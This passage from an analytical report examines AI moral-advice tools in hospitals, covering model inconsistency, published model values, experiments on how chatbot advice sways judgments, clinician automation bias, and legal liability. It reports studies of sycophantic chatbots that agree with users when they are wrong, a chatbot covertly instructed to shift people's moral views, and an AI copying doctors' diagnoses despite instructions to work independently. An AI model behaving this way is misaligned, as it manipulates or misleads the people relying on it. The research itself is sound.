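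Mitsuyama and colleagues did not decide which answers were right, so the study can't show that any model gives good advice. Llama never changed its answer, but it could have been consistently wrong. The cases were in English and left out most of what an ethicist would ask about. No trained ethicist helped write them, and the person who drafted them also helped label them. Agreement was lowest on research ethics, at 60%, but that figure is based on nine cases. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

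### What changes when a hospital switches models

Suppose a hospital switches from one of the four larger models to another to save money. The published splits imply that two of these models chosen at random would give different answers in 12% to 14% of the cases, or about one in eight. The rate for a hospital's own questions could be higher or lower. But if doctors asked the chatbot 400 questions like these in a year, the switch would reverse about 50 of the answers, and the doctors would have no reason to suspect it.

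GPT-5 and Gemini answered yes equally often, but they may have done so in different cases. A manager who compared only the totals would conclude that switching between the models changed nothing, even if the answers to individual cases had changed.

Switching models may also affect how consistent the advice is. GPT-5 gave different answers on different attempts in three of the 60 cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in nine. Two doctors on the same ward could get opposite advice about the same patient, and each might think the other had entered something wrong.

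A supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or screen, so a hospital may not know that it has switched models. An accountability charter therefore needs a rule about updates. Hospitals usually compare products on price, privacy and medical accuracy, none of which would reveal a change in moral advice. A better check would be to put the same hundred dilemmas to the old and new models and have the ethics committee read every case where the answers differ, which would take an afternoon or two.

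### Values that chatbot makers publish

Some makers publish the values they try to give their models. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which it rewrote at length in January 2026. The companies use these prose documents in training and in judging how a model behaves, but a model doesn't look up the relevant paragraph before it answers, so its behaviour can differ from the text.

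OpenAI and Anthropic both let business customers change some defaults but not others. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own top-level rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution allows a business to adjust or restrict Claude's default behavior within limits that Anthropic sets.

A hospital could therefore instruct its chatbot, in one sentence, to treat a competent adult's refusal as decisive, whereas a weighted map like METHAD's can barely express a veto. But nobody can calculate how that instruction will affect the model's answers, so the hospital would have to test it. The model might follow it in plain cases but apply it inconsistently when the patient is 17, is frightened, or has changed her mind twice. A hospital that runs an open model such as Llama on its own computers can also retrain it, though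 few have the staff.

The documents are also too general to settle most medical questions. Anthropic's, for example, leans towards a person's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only that person, which seems to favour a patient who refuses a blood transfusion. But the passage is mainly about people who ask Claude for help with something risky, whereas in a hospital the doctor is asking and the patient is in danger. Both documents offer hospitals little guidance on how long to continue futile treatment or how much a patient's age should count.

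Still, when makers publish a model's values, anyone can compare one version with the next to see what changed, which patients could not do with the liver score. It would help more if makers also published each new model's answers to a fixed set of medical dilemmas, because hospitals could then compare how the models behave as well as how they are meant to behave.

### Are written values easier to inspect than habits?

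Defenders of software reply that people have defaults too, and hide them better. According to a BMJ blog post, algorithms are useful partly because they force people to make their values explicit and decide how to weigh them. Narayanan and colleagues point out that before transplant systems grew so large, individual doctors chose who got an organ, without much formal reasoning or accountability. If a committee quietly favoured patients with supportive families, no one could test it on a thousand invented cases to find out, as they could with software.

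The kidney correction strongly supports this view. Because the race term was a known number in a known formula, hospitals could recalculate a patient's estimate without it and find the date she should have qualified. Thousands of people regained lost waiting time this way. If doctors had instead delayed Black patients because of a vague impression that they were coping well, nobody could have worked out how much time each patient had lost.

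But a written value helps only people who can read it and act on it. The liver score was a formula too, and Meredith's own doctors did not understand it. PSC Support complained that the weight of each factor was unclear. Narayanan and colleagues also suspect that figures can end a debate too early, because a committee that would argue for months over a penalty for drinking will accept a calculation containing value judgements nobody has discussed.

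Human discretion can also make up for a bad default. Transplant centres allocate some livers themselves, and PSC Support calls these "a lifeline" for some of its patients because doctors could use them to help people whom the national score disadvantaged. The charity wants to keep this arrangement until a new scheme has proved fair. But outsiders would struggle to check how those doctors choose, so patients without a persuasive doctor may be losing out unnoticed. It seems best to write the values down but let someone depart from them, as long as that person records why.

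### Ways to make someone look again

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall proposed adjustable values in *Computer knows best?* (2019), which discusses Watson for Oncology. If such a program ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive, it puts longer life ahead of other goals, although some patients would prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. McDougall wanted designers to let each patient's values shape the ranking.

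Adjustable weights are a good idea when only one patient is affected. They can't work for allocating donor livers, because every patient in the queue would choose the weights that put them first. They also need starting values, which busy staff will often leave unchanged, so the built-in values will often remain in use. A doctor who disagrees with the program's recommendation could also change the weights until it matches her own view, and it would then no longer serve as advice. The program should therefore record every change and who made it.

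A log of value choices would tackle the problem earlier. For the liver score, a short entry could have read: "We count benefit over five years because we lack longer data. A patient group objects that this undervalues younger people. Reconsider when ten-year data are available." It would also name whoever approved the choice. Writing the entry would have taken almost no effort, and it would have preserved the objection for staff who joined later. Logs should cover what the software predicts as well as the information it uses, since both the liver score and the care-management score went wrong in what they predicted.

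Expiry dates should be added because nobody has to read a log. Under this rule, a value choice lapses unless a named person renews it and publishes the reasons, so the reviewer has to decide whether the same value would be chosen today. An ordinary review date is weaker. The liver allocation policy that NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) brought into force in October 2025 already provides for annual review, and the five-year limit stayed in place through many meetings about the score.

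A hospital can switch off a moral adviser when its values expire, but a country has to keep allocating livers. The organisation that allocates them would need a fallback, such as a simpler score based on how ill patients are, or permission to renew the old value for a few months while it explains the delay. It would also need money for new software. PSC Support's complaint about agreed changes shows that replacing a default may be harder than deciding to replace it.

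Public consultation brings in people who notice what experts miss. The patient group that objected in 2015 had identified the flaw from the design alone, years before *The Lancet* discussed the score, but the group could not make anyone respond. Consultation would be more useful if the organisation had to publish an answer to each serious objection, including the ones it rejects.

Organisations also have to consider who is likely to take part in a review. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), NHSBT announced on 2 December that children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, after pressure from doctors and families. Children had been waiting five times longer than adults, so the change may well be right. But children attract sympathy that a middle-aged man with alcohol-related liver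 disease does not, and he may have nobody to campaign for him. Asking a random sample of the public about the principles, as well as inviting comments from those affected, would give him a better chance.

Narayanan and colleagues mention that a public process to redesign American kidney allocation took ten years, and that a far worse system stayed in place throughout. Consultation on a single known fault can be much quicker. OPTN asked for public comments on banning the race term in the winter of 2022, and the ban was in force by the end of July.

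## Does the person who signs off really decide?

Hospitals and developers often treat the clinician who approves the software's advice as the person who made the decision. That is fair only if she can depart from the advice and would do so when it is bad. Otherwise her signature is little evidence that she decided, and she may be only a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

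Critics doubt that signing off means much because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. Frequent agreement doesn't prove this bias, since a doctor who agrees with good software 99 times in 100 may have thought carefully every time. Researchers can test for it by planting bad advice and seeing whether she accepts it.

### How far moral advice moves people

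Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report the best-known experiment in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answer was sometimes yes and sometimes no. They then gave Americans one of these answers along with a trolley problem to judge. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path.

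Among people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% thought it right to push the stranger when the advice favoured the sacrifice, but only 25% did when it opposed it. When the researchers attributed the same words to a human moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. They recruited 1,851 people but counted only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was, so the results describe only attentive readers. Nobody judged the case without advice, so the experiment can't show how far either answer moved people from their own view.

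The same team then tested whether the chatbot's influence depended on its arguments. They ran the bridge version again in May 2023 and removed the arguments from half of the answers (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*). The table gives the share of the 1,269 people analysed who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Adviser and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
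|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The reasons made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find dilemmas so uncomfortable that they welcome any way out. If they are right, hospitals may be wrong to expect clinicians to weigh an engine's arguments before agreeing with it.

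A more recent experiment points the other way. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's studies, in which people gave plainly wrong answers because everyone else in the room had. In the new experiment, 165 participants in Russia judged 18 moral dilemmas. A control group worked alone, and the others first heard answers from a group of actors, from a supposed AI, or from a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The supposed AI was a researcher playing recordings in a robotic voice. In 12 of the dilemmas, participants outside the control group heard answers that most people reject.

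People's average scores, where lower means more conformity, were 1.56 when the AI gave only answers, 1.23 when it also gave reasons and 1.12 with the group of human actors. The reasons made a large difference (0.80 standard deviations), and with them the AI influenced people about as much as the actors did. Perhaps reasons matter more when a machine repeatedly gives answers that people dislike. Some participants who heard only answers told interviewers that the AI must be poorly trained, a conclusion they could hardly have reached from one piece of advice.

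In the human group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from what they wrote on a private form. With the reasoning AI, 2.6% did. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the actors changed what people said aloud, while the AI changed their minds. That may be right, but people have less reason to hide disagreement from a machine, so matching answers are weaker evidence of a changed mind than they appear.

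*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice affected their decisions about as much as an expert's did, but it had less effect on decisions that rested on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced, while trust in AI was unrelated to the effect. If the same is true of doctors, those most afraid of being wrong may be the most easily influenced, even if they don't particularly trust the software.

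What people say about AI advice is also a poor guide to how they will respond to it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used dilemmas that readers had sent to the *New York Times* ethics column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of choices favoured a human adviser over a chatbot. Among people who read the columnist's advice and GPT-4's side by side, the human share was 53.2%, or 46.3% when the researchers hid who had written which. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that staff who say they would never take moral advice from a machine will ignore it once it is on the screen.

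These participants may have been sensible to like what they read. In a pilot study, a small panel of academics and clergy found GPT-4's advice about as useful as the columnist's. Being open to good advice is a virtue, and because philosophers disagree about the right answer to trolley problems, the trolley experiments can't show whether people were open to good advice or too easily swayed. The experiments do show that advice in either direction moves many people, so at least some of them are not judging the advice on its merits.

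### Whether people notice

A clinician who knows that an engine has swayed her can correct for it. When Krügel and colleagues asked their first group whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. This figure doesn't by itself prove self-deception, though people often cite it as proof. In the bridge version, the 38-point gap between the two advice groups (63% and 25%) means that at least 38 people in 100 gave an answer that depended on which advice they read. Each of them would have given one of the two answers anyway, and chance decided which advice they got, so for about half of them the advice changed nothing. The advice therefore changed roughly 19 answers in 100, and the other 81 people could truthfully say it had made no difference.

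The better evidence comes from what participants thought they would have said without advice. The advice was randomly assigned, so the groups' answers should have been similar. But participants whose advice had favoured the sacrifice still leaned towards it, and the gap between the groups was mostly as wide as in their actual judgments. They had mistaken the chatbot's opinion for their own. People were also more likely to see this influence on others, since only 67% thought that other participants would have judged the same without advice.

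*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the influence may last. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong discussed misdeeds, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. If someone had rated an act as very immoral, the chatbot argued for leniency. These ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale and were 6.8 two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for severity, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which left their ratings unchanged.

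High and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which would produce a similar pattern, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. Views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed far less consistently, so a person may come to see an act differently without wanting to respond to it differently.

Warning people about software may not reduce its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk about a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that flatters its users and agrees with them. Some saw a banner reading "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." They trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure that they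 had been right in the quarrel and no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, and a personal quarrel differs from a clinical decision. Still, a disclaimer on a hospital's screen could easily have the same effect, making staff more suspicious of the engine without stopping them from following its advice.

### What happens when the reader is a clinician

Clinicians are trained and experienced, and they could lose their licences, so they might be harder to sway. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) tested 283 doctors, nurses and other staff in palliative care, nearly all in Britain. Each read five summaries of patients with advanced cancer, estimated the chance that the patient would survive two weeks, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The advice was identical for everyone,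 but half believed that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from a clinician in another profession.

The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The average was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the colleague. A clinician who began at 60% and received advice of 80% would therefore move to about 69% if the advice came from the algorithm and 66% if it came from the colleague. The preference for the algorithm did not vary with years of experience. The researchers had told the algorithm group that the algorithm was only as accurate as a doctor or a nurse.

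Both sides can cite this result. Clinicians favoured the algorithm for no good reason, but they still gave more than half the weight to their own judgement, so they did not simply obey it. The question was also a factual one, and a nurse who defers to an algorithm about survival might not defer to it about whether to override a patient.

Trials in which the advice is wrong provide more worrying evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning,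 against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, the loss on the affected ones was about 28 points.

However, every group used ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals did worse with incorrect AI advice than with none. Doctors also defer to advice they think came from a person. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an earlier study in which bad advice misled doctors whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist.

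Sánchez's (2026) review of this research, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from real consultations by doctors who had help from a chatbot and doctors who had none, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This is somewhat reassuring because it makes wholesale copying unlikely. It is weaker evidence against rare lapses, because a doctor who wrongly deferred to the chatbot in one consultation out of fifty would still produce ordinary-looking notes.

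*Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Doctors are therefore probably more likely to defer to moral advice on questions such as futile treatment than in the refusal case, where the patient has just said no.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how people feel about their decisions when software has narrowed the options. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

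People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants rejected every option in under 2% of decisions, probably because doing so could not save the drone. The people who felt less responsible did not hold the developer more responsible.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, provided a meaningful choice remains. They also recognize the danger of "pseudo-choices", which look like decisions but can't change the outcome. Nobody could have prevented the crash in their last trial, yet people who had picked one of two options felt more responsible than people who had been given only one. A hospital could therefore make staff feel more accountable by adding an option that makes no difference to the outcome.

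A "reject" button gives a clinician a real choice only if pressing it has a useful result. It does in the refusal case, where rejecting the advice means respecting the patient's refusal. But if a doctor rejects a transplant ranking and the system just shows it to her again, she has no more control than the drone's supervisors had in the final trial.

Doctors can also feel less responsible than they are. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026 for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. All of them used AI, 15 at least several times a week, mainly for possible diagnoses and questions about medication. Eleven said explicitly that responsibility stays with the doctor. Yet the trainees described relief, because the AI offered an outside view that made decisions feel easier, and several recognised that this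 feeling could mislead them. Seven raised the worry that doctors who use AI may feel less responsible or push decisions onto it. Several also thought that nobody should delegate decisions about a patient's values or existence to AI. The sample was small and the doctors volunteered, so the interviews show that some trainees feel this relief, but not how common it is.

Other people may judge a doctor's responsibility differently. In a short workshop paper, *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) argue that software can acquire authority simply by seeming fluent and confident, even if nobody has formally given it any. A family that hears "the system recommended it" may come to see the software as the decision-maker. Jurors also attribute responsibility when they judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice, and their views can matter a great deal to the doctor without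 settling whether she was at fault.

None of these studies measures actual responsibility, which depends on what the doctor could have known and done. But the experiments suggest that she may be unable to tell by introspection whether a recommendation has swayed her. That doesn't excuse her if she knew of the danger and had an easy way to check. Doctors who accept gifts from drug companies may sincerely believe that the gifts don't affect their prescribing, and the profession has responded by restricting the gifts. Similarly, it would be unreasonable for a hospital to rely on each doctor's belief that she makes up her own mind.

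### From a written case to a ward

The experiments on moral advice tested members of the public, while those on clinicians tested diagnosis or prognosis. Applying their results to a doctor who takes moral advice assumes that she resembles the public and that moral questions resemble medical ones. Both assumptions are plausible but have little direct support.

A written case also leaves out the patient. A woman who refuses blood can object again when the nurse brings in the bag, but the stranger on the bridge can't plead for his life. The woman's doctor has met her, will have to face her afterwards and could lose the licence to practise. This should make a doctor more independent than someone paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey.

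Other differences could make doctors defer more on a ward than in the experiments. The trial in Pakistan planted errors in half the cases for one group, but a good engine might be wrong once in 200. A doctor who has seen 199 sound recommendations has less reason to be alert for an error in the next one. She may also be tired, busy with other patients and worried about what a senior colleague will say if she goes against the hospital's software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of diagnostic support have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, not conversations that unfold as the doctor thinks. The rate of deference on a ward could therefore be lower or higher than in the experiments.

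### What would make the review real

The most popular remedy is to have people decide before they see the software's advice, but the best trial of it found no clear benefit over seeing the advice first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors either to see an AI's opinion at the start or to give their own diagnosis first. The groups scored 85% and 82% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance, and both beat the 75% that doctors reached with ordinary resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about nine points better.

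But the AI in this trial was usually right, so being swayed by it was mostly good. The trial doesn't show whether deciding first protects doctors from bad advice, which is the reason for doing it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends an independent first assessment, while the paper on radiology calls its similar proposal only a hypothesis. People who write down their own view first can also still be swayed. The palliative care staff gave their own estimates first and still moved towards the algorithm's.

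The stronger argument for deciding first is that it leaves a record. People are bad at reconstructing what they would have thought without advice, and a note made beforehand means they don't have to. In the refusal case, the doctor would have written something like "competent, has refused blood, do not transfuse" before the engine gave its score. To follow the engine, she would have had to cross that out and explain why. The hospital should also hide her note from the engine until the engine has answered, because Everett and colleagues saw signs that their AI copied the doctors' diagnoses despite instructions to work independently.

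**Showing reasons on both sides.** Krügel and colleagues made the seemingly sensible suggestion in 2023 that users ask a chatbot for alternative arguments. Studies of explanations have had mixed results. Explanations made no difference in the bridge experiment and made unpopular answers more persuasive in the Russian one. The sepsis paper describes a randomised study in which they did not fully protect clinicians from a biased model, and *Cognitive reshaping* warns that they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

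The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several kinds of explanation in radiology. Doctors did best with step-by-step reasoning, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A list of diagnoses isn't the same as a set of arguments for and against treatment, but the result suggests that showing more alternatives won't necessarily make people think harder. Before a hospital pays for a screen that shows both sides in two columns, someone should test it by giving clinicians moral advice that is known to be bad.

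**Warnings about the particular case.** General labels did little in the experiment with the flattering chatbot, but specific ones may do more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which were seriously wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

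This is the most direct evidence that a hospital can reduce automation bias. The method would need adapting for moral advice, because other models can't certify a moral answer as accurate. A light could still turn amber when the models disagree, to show the doctor that the question is open. It would fail when all the models make the same mistake, and a green light might then make her less careful than no light at all.

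The draft charter for the engine in the refusal case already includes tracking how often staff override it, but this rate is easy to misread. Suppose an engine makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Staff who reject those 50 and staff who reject 50 good ones have the same override rate of 5%. There also seems to be no trial showing that tracking this rate improves anyone's judgement.

A more useful measure is how often staff catch advice that is known to be wrong. Planting false advice about real patients would be dangerous, but the sepsis paper recommends simulations with deliberate errors. A hospital could give each department 20 invented cases a year, including a few in which the software recommends giving a transfusion to a competent patient who has refused it. If a third of the staff approve the transfusion, the hospital learns that their sign-off is a weaker safeguard than it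 had assumed.

**Protected time.** Nobody can review advice properly in seven seconds, the limit for the drone's supervisors. But more time is not enough by itself. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Time probably helps most when a clinician can use it to learn more, by talking to the patient again or calling someone who disagrees.

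The German trainees' interviews support this. Several said that working alone made them more tempted to accept an AI's answer, and one said that in a hospital you just call the senior doctor. When they were very unsure, they still preferred to ask an experienced colleague. A newly qualified doctor looking at a score of 0.6 at three in the morning would gain more from a senior colleague who answers the phone than from ten more minutes alone with the screen.

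## Can a moral error be proved in court?

Apart from no-fault compensation, most ways of making someone pay for harm depend on showing that something was wrong, such as a person's carelessness or a product's defect. A patient who sues over a wrong dose can call an expert to tell the court what the right dose was, but experts may disagree about what the right moral advice was.

Sceptics conclude that courts can't deal with moral mistakes. Their opponents reply that judges regularly rule on consent and discrimination even though philosophers disagree about them. The refusal case supports this reply, but some disputes about end-of-life treatment support the sceptics.

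### A life-saving transfusion as a legal wrong

In 1979 Georgette Malette, aged 57, arrived at a hospital in northern Ontario unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash that had killed her husband. A nurse found a signed card in her purse on which Malette identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances. The doctor on duty, David Shulman, knew about the card and gave her blood anyway. When her daughter arrived and told him to stop, he refused. Malette recovered well and sued him.

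In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a $20,000 award against Dr. Shulman for battery, even though he had not been negligent and had caused Malette no bodily harm. The trial judge had found that he treated her competently and may well have saved her life.

Battery means intentionally touching someone without consent in a way that is harmful or offends a reasonable sense of dignity. Shulman's honest belief that the blood was necessary was no defence. He had also wondered whether Malette had changed her religion, signed the card under pressure or misunderstood the risks. The judges dismissed these doubts as speculation because he had no evidence for them.

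The woman in the refusal case has an even stronger claim, because she was awake and refused the blood herself. The engine's score of 0.6 is unlikely to help her doctor. If a doctor's own sincere judgement that blood is necessary doesn't excuse him, a program's score shouldn't either. Courts elsewhere need not follow an Ontario ruling, but the principle is widely accepted. In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights affirmed that a competent adult may ordinarily refuse treatment even if the refusal is fatal.

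A doctor might worry that if she respects the refusal and the patient dies, the family will sue her instead. Shulman's lawyers raised this dilemma, and the Ontario Court of Appeal answered that a doctor who honours such a card breaches no duty to the patient or the family. So at least in Ontario, respecting the refusal is legally safe, even though the engine advises against it.

The judges in 1990 said that Shulman could have given blood if he had had evidence that the card did not express Malette's true wishes. They did not have to consider whether a preference predictor's estimate would count as such evidence. Suppose a predictor had estimated a 70% chance that she would accept blood. If the estimate came from the answers of other women her age, it would be little better than Shulman's speculation. If it came from recent messages in which she described leaving her religion, the messages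 themselves would be evidence, and Shulman could show them to the court without the predictor.

### The harder claim against the developer

Battery is a claim against the person who touched the patient, and the developer never touched her. Malette's claim against the hospital failed, although a hospital that employs its doctors may be liable for what they do. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the woman must prove that it owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her damage.

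It is arguable whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care, but a company that sells an engine to advise on particular patients should foresee that its advice will affect them. Breach is easier to prove than it first appears, because the law already treats a competent adult's refusal of treatment as decisive, so the court doesn't need a theory of how much autonomy matters. An engine that recommends treatment despite such a refusal is wrong by that standard, and a developer that never tested it on refusals was careless. If the patient claims under product liability instead, she can point to the same output as the defect.

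Causation is harder to prove because the doctor made the final decision. In English law the patient must show that, more likely than not, the doctor would have respected her refusal if the engine had not advised against doing so.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose 100 similar doctors each have a patient like her. Without the engine's advice, 10 of them would give blood, and with it 30 do. The advice then caused 20 of the 30 transfusions, so the chance that it caused any one patient's transfusion is two in three. But if 20 doctors would have given blood anyway, that chance falls to one in three. Every patient would then lose on these figures alone, although the advice caused 10 unwanted transfusions. In general, if the advice never dissuades a doctor from giving blood, a patient can win on statistics alone only if it more than doubles the number of transfusions.

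A court would also hear from the doctor, but she may not know what she would have decided without the engine. People in the trolley experiments were poor judges of what they would have said without advice. A note she wrote before seeing the score would be far better evidence that the engine changed her mind.

The last step is damage. The European product liability rules probably don't compensate the woman for being appalled if she is healthy, and negligence law also usually requires a recognised injury. Damages for distress are easier to get in battery. Malette was awarded $20,000 for mental distress, and the appeal judges upheld the award, although they saw some force in Shulman's argument for a token sum.

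Even a patient who sues for battery is wise to bring evidence of distress. A summary on the Supreme Court of Canada's website describes a later Ontario case in which a jury found that one man had punched another but had not injured him. The trial judge refused to award even nominal damages, and the appeal failed.

Awards also tend to be small compared with the cost of suing. Spain had to pay Rosa Pindo Mulla, the patient in the European case, €12,000 for the harm and €14,000 for her costs, according to the Council of Europe's *ECHR Grand Chamber ruling against Spain*. Many patients with a good claim would reasonably decide not to sue.

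### When reasonable ethicists disagree

In an invented case, an 84-year-old man with advanced dementia has pneumonia for the third time in a year. He never told anyone what treatment he would want. His son asks for a ventilator, but the doctor suspects that it would only prolong his dying. The hospital's moral-advice software scores ventilation at 0.4 and displays "not recommended". The doctor follows the advice, the man dies, and the son sues.

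This time the damage is obvious, but it is unclear whether anyone did wrong. The son finds an ethicist who would have tried the ventilator for a week, and the hospital finds one who would not have started it. Both ethicists are experienced and have good reasons.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out English law's established rule for experts who disagree. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts is not negligent merely because other doctors would have acted differently. In that case, doctors gave a man electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and he suffered severe injuries. Medical practice varied at the time, so they were not negligent. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis.

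The rule protects the doctor in the ventilator case, but it would have protected her equally if she had ventilated the patient. Under negligence law, the engine's advice would have been acceptable either way. Battery doesn't help the son either, since he is complaining about treatment his father did not receive. The judges in *Malette* expressly left aside cases involving terminally ill patients with living wills and families who want to end treatment for a patient in a vegetative state.

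Courts can still settle such disputes if someone asks them in time. In an earlier case, *Glass*, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because no court had helped resolve a dispute between doctors and a patient's family. A judge can decide whether a living patient should have a ventilator without finding that anyone made a mistake, but a judge who is asked for compensation after the patient's death has to find that someone did.

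The sceptics are therefore right about the 0.4 itself, if responsible experts would defend it. But the son may be able to prove other errors in the engine without showing that ventilation was right:

- **It may hide how open the question is.** If ethicists are evenly divided and the screen says only "not recommended", the screen misleads the doctor about the state of expert opinion.
- **It may contradict itself.** If a chatbot answers yes on Monday and no on Tuesday to the same question about the same patient, it can't be a reliable guide, whichever answer is better. Berz suggests that using AI with known inconsistencies of this kind could be negligent.
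- **It may start from a false fact.** An engine that gives the man a 5% chance of leaving hospital when the true figure is 30% has made an ordinary medical error.
- **It may not do what its developer promised.** If the developer told the hospital that a family's views would count heavily and they barely count, the hospital can prove this by changing that one answer and running the case again.

These errors would help the son's claim only if they affected the outcome. The claim could still fail if the doctor would have withheld the ventilator anyway, or if the man would have died on it.

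### Judging how people decided

A court that can't judge whether a moral answer is right may still be able to judge how people reached it. *Pindo Mulla* is the best example, although it was a human rights claim against a state and involved no software.

Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness, registered an advance directive refusing blood in August 2017. In June 2018 she was losing blood in hospital in Soria, where she again refused a transfusion and signed a form recording her refusal. The hospital sent her by ambulance to La Paz, a Madrid hospital known for treatment without transfusions. During the journey, three anaesthetists at La Paz faxed a duty judge to ask what to do. They did not name her or mention the form or the directive. They described her refusal as verbal and wrongly said that she was refusing "all types of treatment". An hour later, the judge authorised whatever was necessary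 to save her.

Pindo Mulla was fully alert when she arrived, but nobody told her about the judge's order or went through the usual consent procedure. Surgeons removed her uterus, and she received three transfusions during the operation.

The European Court of Human Rights said it couldn't assess whether the patient had been capable of deciding at that point, so it examined the process instead. Nobody had given the duty judge the crucial facts. The judge's order did not address whether the patient could still decide for herself, and the Spanish appeal court never found out why its copy of the consent form was unsigned. All 17 European judges found a violation, and the eight who dissented in part disagreed only about the compensation, according to Introvigne in *Blood Transfusions and Jehovah's Witnesses*.

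The duty judge was in much the same position as an ethical engine, which also has to answer quickly from a short description that someone else typed. A court reviewing an engine's advice could ask the same questions about what information the advice was based on, what was missing and whether anyone spoke to the patient before acting.

The European judges also said that if doctors in an emergency have reasonable grounds to doubt a refusal, they must make reasonable efforts to resolve the doubt, and if they can't, they should save the patient's life. A hospital could write this rule into its instructions for an engine. In an earlier example, a technician had lost an unconscious man's refusal. The rule would protect the man's doctor, because she searched his record and found nothing. It wouldn't protect a doctor who had heard the refusal herself.

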